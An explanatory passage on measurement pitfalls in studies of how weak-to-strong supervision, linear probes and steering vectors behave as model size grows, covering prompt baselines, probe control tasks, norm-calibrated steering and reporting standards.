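Suppose a small model gets 55% of questions right with only a prompt, and 70% after training on weak labels. A larger model gets 80% with the prompt and 85% after training. The benefit of training drops from 15 points to 5, which looks like a decline on a plot. But pointing has become easier, because the larger model does better with a prompt alone than the smaller one does after training. If the ceilings are 85% for the small model and 90% for the larger one, training also recovered half of what the prompt missed in each.

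Something similar happened in the language experiments, where prompting became competitive with finetuning only in the largest models. PGR doesn't reflect this because its formula leaves out the prompted model's score. If a supervisor scores 60%, its student 78% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 60%. But if the same model scored 80% with just a prompt, finetuning on the weak labels made it worse, as happened to some of OpenAI's chess students.

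*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a different baseline, a strong model trained directly on a limited number of correct labels. It compares the two models' excess errors, meaning errors beyond the unavoidable ones:

outperforming ratio = excess error of the directly trained model / excess error of the weakly supervised student

A ratio below 1 means that training the strong model directly on the few correct labels would have worked better. This test is practical because someone who has some correct labels must decide how to use them.

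A baseline can be misleading too. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* found that the strong model did much worse with no examples than with examples from the weak model in its prompt, so a poor prompt can understate what a model can do. Burns and colleagues suspect that having seen similar tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps finetuning, so some of the improvement in prompting may come from familiarity with those tasks.

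### What a probe can learn by itself

A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activations it reads, so it usually has more weights on a larger model, whose activations are usually wider. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred labels, a probe can usually fit its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Overfitting this way can lower its accuracy on new examples and make the larger model look worse. But if the same words appear in training and testing, a probe that memorizes words can score well on new examples without detecting the concept.

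Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this kind of memorization. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

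selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was about as accurate at reading grammar as the linear one, but it was far better at memorizing.

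Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. The same reversal could occur between two model sizes. A probe also scored 96.3% on a network with random weights that took ELMo's word embeddings as input, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model learned grammar from context.

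The correction also has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, after its prompt-based method reached 74.5% on one. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity for two grammatical properties rose steadily during training but stayed negative, because word identity was easier to read than the properties. If word identity is easier to read in larger models, their selectivity could fall even though they represent the concept just as well, so researchers should report accuracy on both the concept and the control task.

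Another option is to give every probe the same number of inputs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this as a control, using multiplication by a random matrix to reduce the activations to 64 numbers. Doing this for models of different sizes would make their probes equally large, but it could put larger models at a disadvantage, since reducing 8,000 numbers to 64 discards more than reducing 900 does.

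### Concepts that a probe misses

A low probe score may only mean that the concept isn't in a form the probe can detect. Burns and colleagues raised a linear probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%, closing 60% of the gap to full finetuning, by first finetuning the model on weak labels. That step used no ground-truth labels, so the improvement probably came mostly from rearranging what the model already represented. A difference between two models that score 72% and 78% could likewise come from how they arrange the same information.

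*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a more extreme case. Vectors for the colors of objects could steer most of the models tested, but no probe could recover the colors from the models' activations. In a Llama model, the correct color was among a probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but the score on the control task was 88.2%. The same kind of probe scored only 40% for capital cities in that model, but this is better evidence of a readable concept because the control score was 13%.

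### Probe accuracy across model sizes

The largest recent study found a steady improvement with size. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 pretrained models from five families, using six tasks that included recognizing false statements and harmful requests. Each dataset had up to a million labeled examples. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For false statements, the error in seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters roughly followed

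error = 0.15 × N^−0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size thus lowers the error by about 14%. The error fell with size in every family on every task, though at very different rates.

Wider activations did not make these probes harder to train. The probe on the largest Qwen2.5 model had about 30 times as many weights as the one on the smallest, but it needed only about 240 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, while the smallest model's probe needed about 8,200. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but their examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, so memorizing words would help a probe less.

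A study with just two of these models could have reached the opposite conclusion. The 3-billion-parameter model needed about 8,500 labels to bring the error on false statements down to 0.15, the 7-billion model needed 16,000, and the 14-billion model needed 3,700. The lowest error rose with size in one of the six pairs of neighboring sizes, but it fell in every run of three or more. The estimated rate of improvement became fairly stable once the largest model in the comparison was about ten times the size of the smallest.

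The trend also depends on which layer the probe reads. In all seven Qwen2.5 models, the best layer was about two thirds to four fifths of the way through. Reading the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest, so using only the last layer would overestimate how much size helps. Burns and colleagues read only the final activations, so their 72% may understate what a probe on an earlier layer could find.

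Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, also probed the last layer. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A probe counted as successful if it clearly beat probes trained on shuffled labels. The share of sets with a successful probe ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

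Some of that rise comes from the method. Li and Kim also checked which sentence in each pair the models assigned the higher probability, a test that needs no probe. In small models, the probes were up to 13 points less accurate than this test at picking the grammatical sentence, but in large models they were up to 7 points more accurate. So the effect of size looks greater with a probe than with probabilities, even though both are supposed to measure the same knowledge.

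The range of model sizes tested also affects whether a trend appears. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could read which item a prompt had linked to another. The probes were close to chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and scored between 0.65 and 0.71 in all the models with a billion or more. A study that started at a billion parameters would have found almost no trend.

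An easy dataset can hide a trend too. Wu and Wei found that a classifier based only on which words appeared had AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00 across 14 publicly available safety datasets. On half of them, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.90 with 32 labels, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better.

### The dose of a steering vector

Adding the same vector can affect one model much more than another, because the norm, or length, of activations differs between models and usually grows from layer to layer. A vector of length 10 is a fifth as long as an activation of length 50, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. If a larger model has longer activations, the same vector may have less effect even though the concept is no harder to steer.

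Researchers can correct for this by calibrating the strength to the norm:

1. Run ordinary prompts through each model and record the average norm *m* of the activations at the layer to be steered.
2. Scale the steering vector to a length of 1.
3. Multiply it by *r* × *m*, using the same *r* for every model, such as 0.05 for a push 5% as long as a typical activation.
4. Repeat this for a range of values of *r*, and record both the intended effect and any damage to the output.

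The last step is necessary because pushes of the same relative length can differ in strength. An activation of length 100 typically extends about 100/√896, or 3.3, along a randomly chosen direction if it consists of 896 numbers, but only about 1.1 if it consists of 8,192. A push of length 5 is then 1.5 times the usual amount in the narrower model and 4.5 times in the wider one, so calibrating by norm alone could make steering look too harsh in larger models. Real activations don't spread evenly over all directions, so it is better to also measure how much they normally vary along the steering vector.

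Differences in steering strength could explain part of the decline in the Llama 2 refusal study, but they do not easily explain the decline in the Gemma 3 forum experiment, because that experiment tested a range of strengths.

### Comparing models from different families

Studies often combine model families to cover more sizes, but the families differ in their training data and methods. In Wu and Wei's fitted curves for false statements, the probe error is about 0.055 for a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters and about 0.083 for an OLMo 3 model with 32 billion. Someone who compared only these two models would conclude that larger models represent truth less clearly, although the error falls with size in both families. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tests several families because models of similar size can behave differently.

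Models in the same family may also have been trained differently. Wu and Wei found that, at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the instruction-tuned version had a probe error 13 to 40% lower than the pretrained version. Comparing a small instruction-tuned model with a large pretrained one could therefore produce a false decline. Later training also lowered the error for OLMo 3 7B, from 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining to 0.111 in the released model.

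### Choosing settings with the true labels

Using correct labels to decide when to stop training can also distort a trend with size. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that this raised PGR by about 10 points compared with stopping based on held-out weak labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the gain was about 15 points with plain finetuning but only 5 with the confidence loss. Because large students with weak supervisors gain the most, the practice can hide a decline that would appear in real use.

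Picking the best of many noisy results also inflates the score. If ten versions of a student are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.5 points too high on average. With a gap of 4 points, that adds 38 points to PGR. The real effect is smaller because successive versions from a single training run usually make similar errors. Burns and colleagues still acknowledge that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason. They checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

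### Averages and familiar questions

Burns and colleagues summarize the language tasks by the median, which can rise even when results on some tasks get worse. Suppose the PGRs on five tasks are 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70% for a small student, and 0, 5, 45, 75 and 90% for a large one. The median rises from 40 to 45%, although PGR falls on two tasks. On some of the 22 real datasets, larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels, so a larger student could do worse on those for reasons unrelated to the weak supervisor.

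Questions that also appear in the pretraining text can hide a decline, because larger models memorize more. Suppose a small model has memorized the answers to 5% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right, while a large model has memorized 20% and gets 65% of the others right. Their overall scores are 71.5% and 72%, so the larger model looks slightly better even though it does worse on questions it hasn't memorized. Questions written after the models' training data was collected would reveal the decline.

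### All-or-nothing scores

Some tests count an answer as correct only if every part of it is right. If an answer has ten independent steps and a model gets each step right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step, the score is 3%, and at 90% it is 35%. Steady improvement per step therefore looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

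Such a score can even fall as a model improves, if larger models write longer answers. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a ten-step answer correctly 60% of the time, while one that gets 97% right but takes 25 steps succeeds only 47% of the time. Scoring each step separately would show the improvement.

Scores with an upper limit can also make progress seem to stop. In Wu and Wei's formula, growing from 1 to 2 billion parameters raises AUROC by about 0.021, while growing from 32 to 64 billion raises it by only 0.010, yet each step removes 14% of the remaining error. A plot of AUROC therefore flattens even though the error, plotted on a logarithmic scale, keeps falling in a straight line.

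### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with open models, which helps show how much the results depend on OpenAI's models and data. It used weak labels instead of correct ones to decide when to stop training, and the student still beat its supervisor, so the basic effect does not seem to depend on OpenAI's models or on stopping with the true labels. EleutherAI left four of its 25 datasets out of later comparisons because the supervisor, student and ceiling all had AUROCs above 0.999 on them, and PGR is not meaningful when there is almost no gap between supervisor and ceiling.

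Attempts to improve on ordinary training mostly failed:

- The student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently help.
- Two alternatives to the confidence loss were not convincingly better than the standard training objective. One rewarded confident predictions, and the other skipped examples on which the student was already confident.
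- Probes trained on the strong model's activations and the weak labels did worse on many datasets than finetuning the model on the same labels. Using the probes to remove or relabel suspicious examples did not work well either.

On many datasets, finetuning on weak labels brought out what the strong model knew, while these probes, using the same labels, did not. If only the probes had been tested, weak labels would have seemed unable to bring out that knowledge.

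EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but cautions that the failed methods might work in larger models. The replication supports the finding that students can outperform their supervisors, but it can't confirm that PGR rises with student size because it used only one pair of models.

### What a claim of decline should report

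- The accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling at every size, with their uncertainty, and not just PGR.
- How well each model does with a good prompt and no training.
- Results for at least four sizes from one family, with the largest at least ten times the size of the smallest and all trained in the same way.
- For probes, the score on a control task, the number of labels and the layers tested.
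- For steering, the intended effect and the damage over a range of strengths, relative to the size of each model's activations.
- Every use of correct labels in choosing methods, settings or stopping points.
- Results for each task separately, including new questions and a score that gives partial credit.
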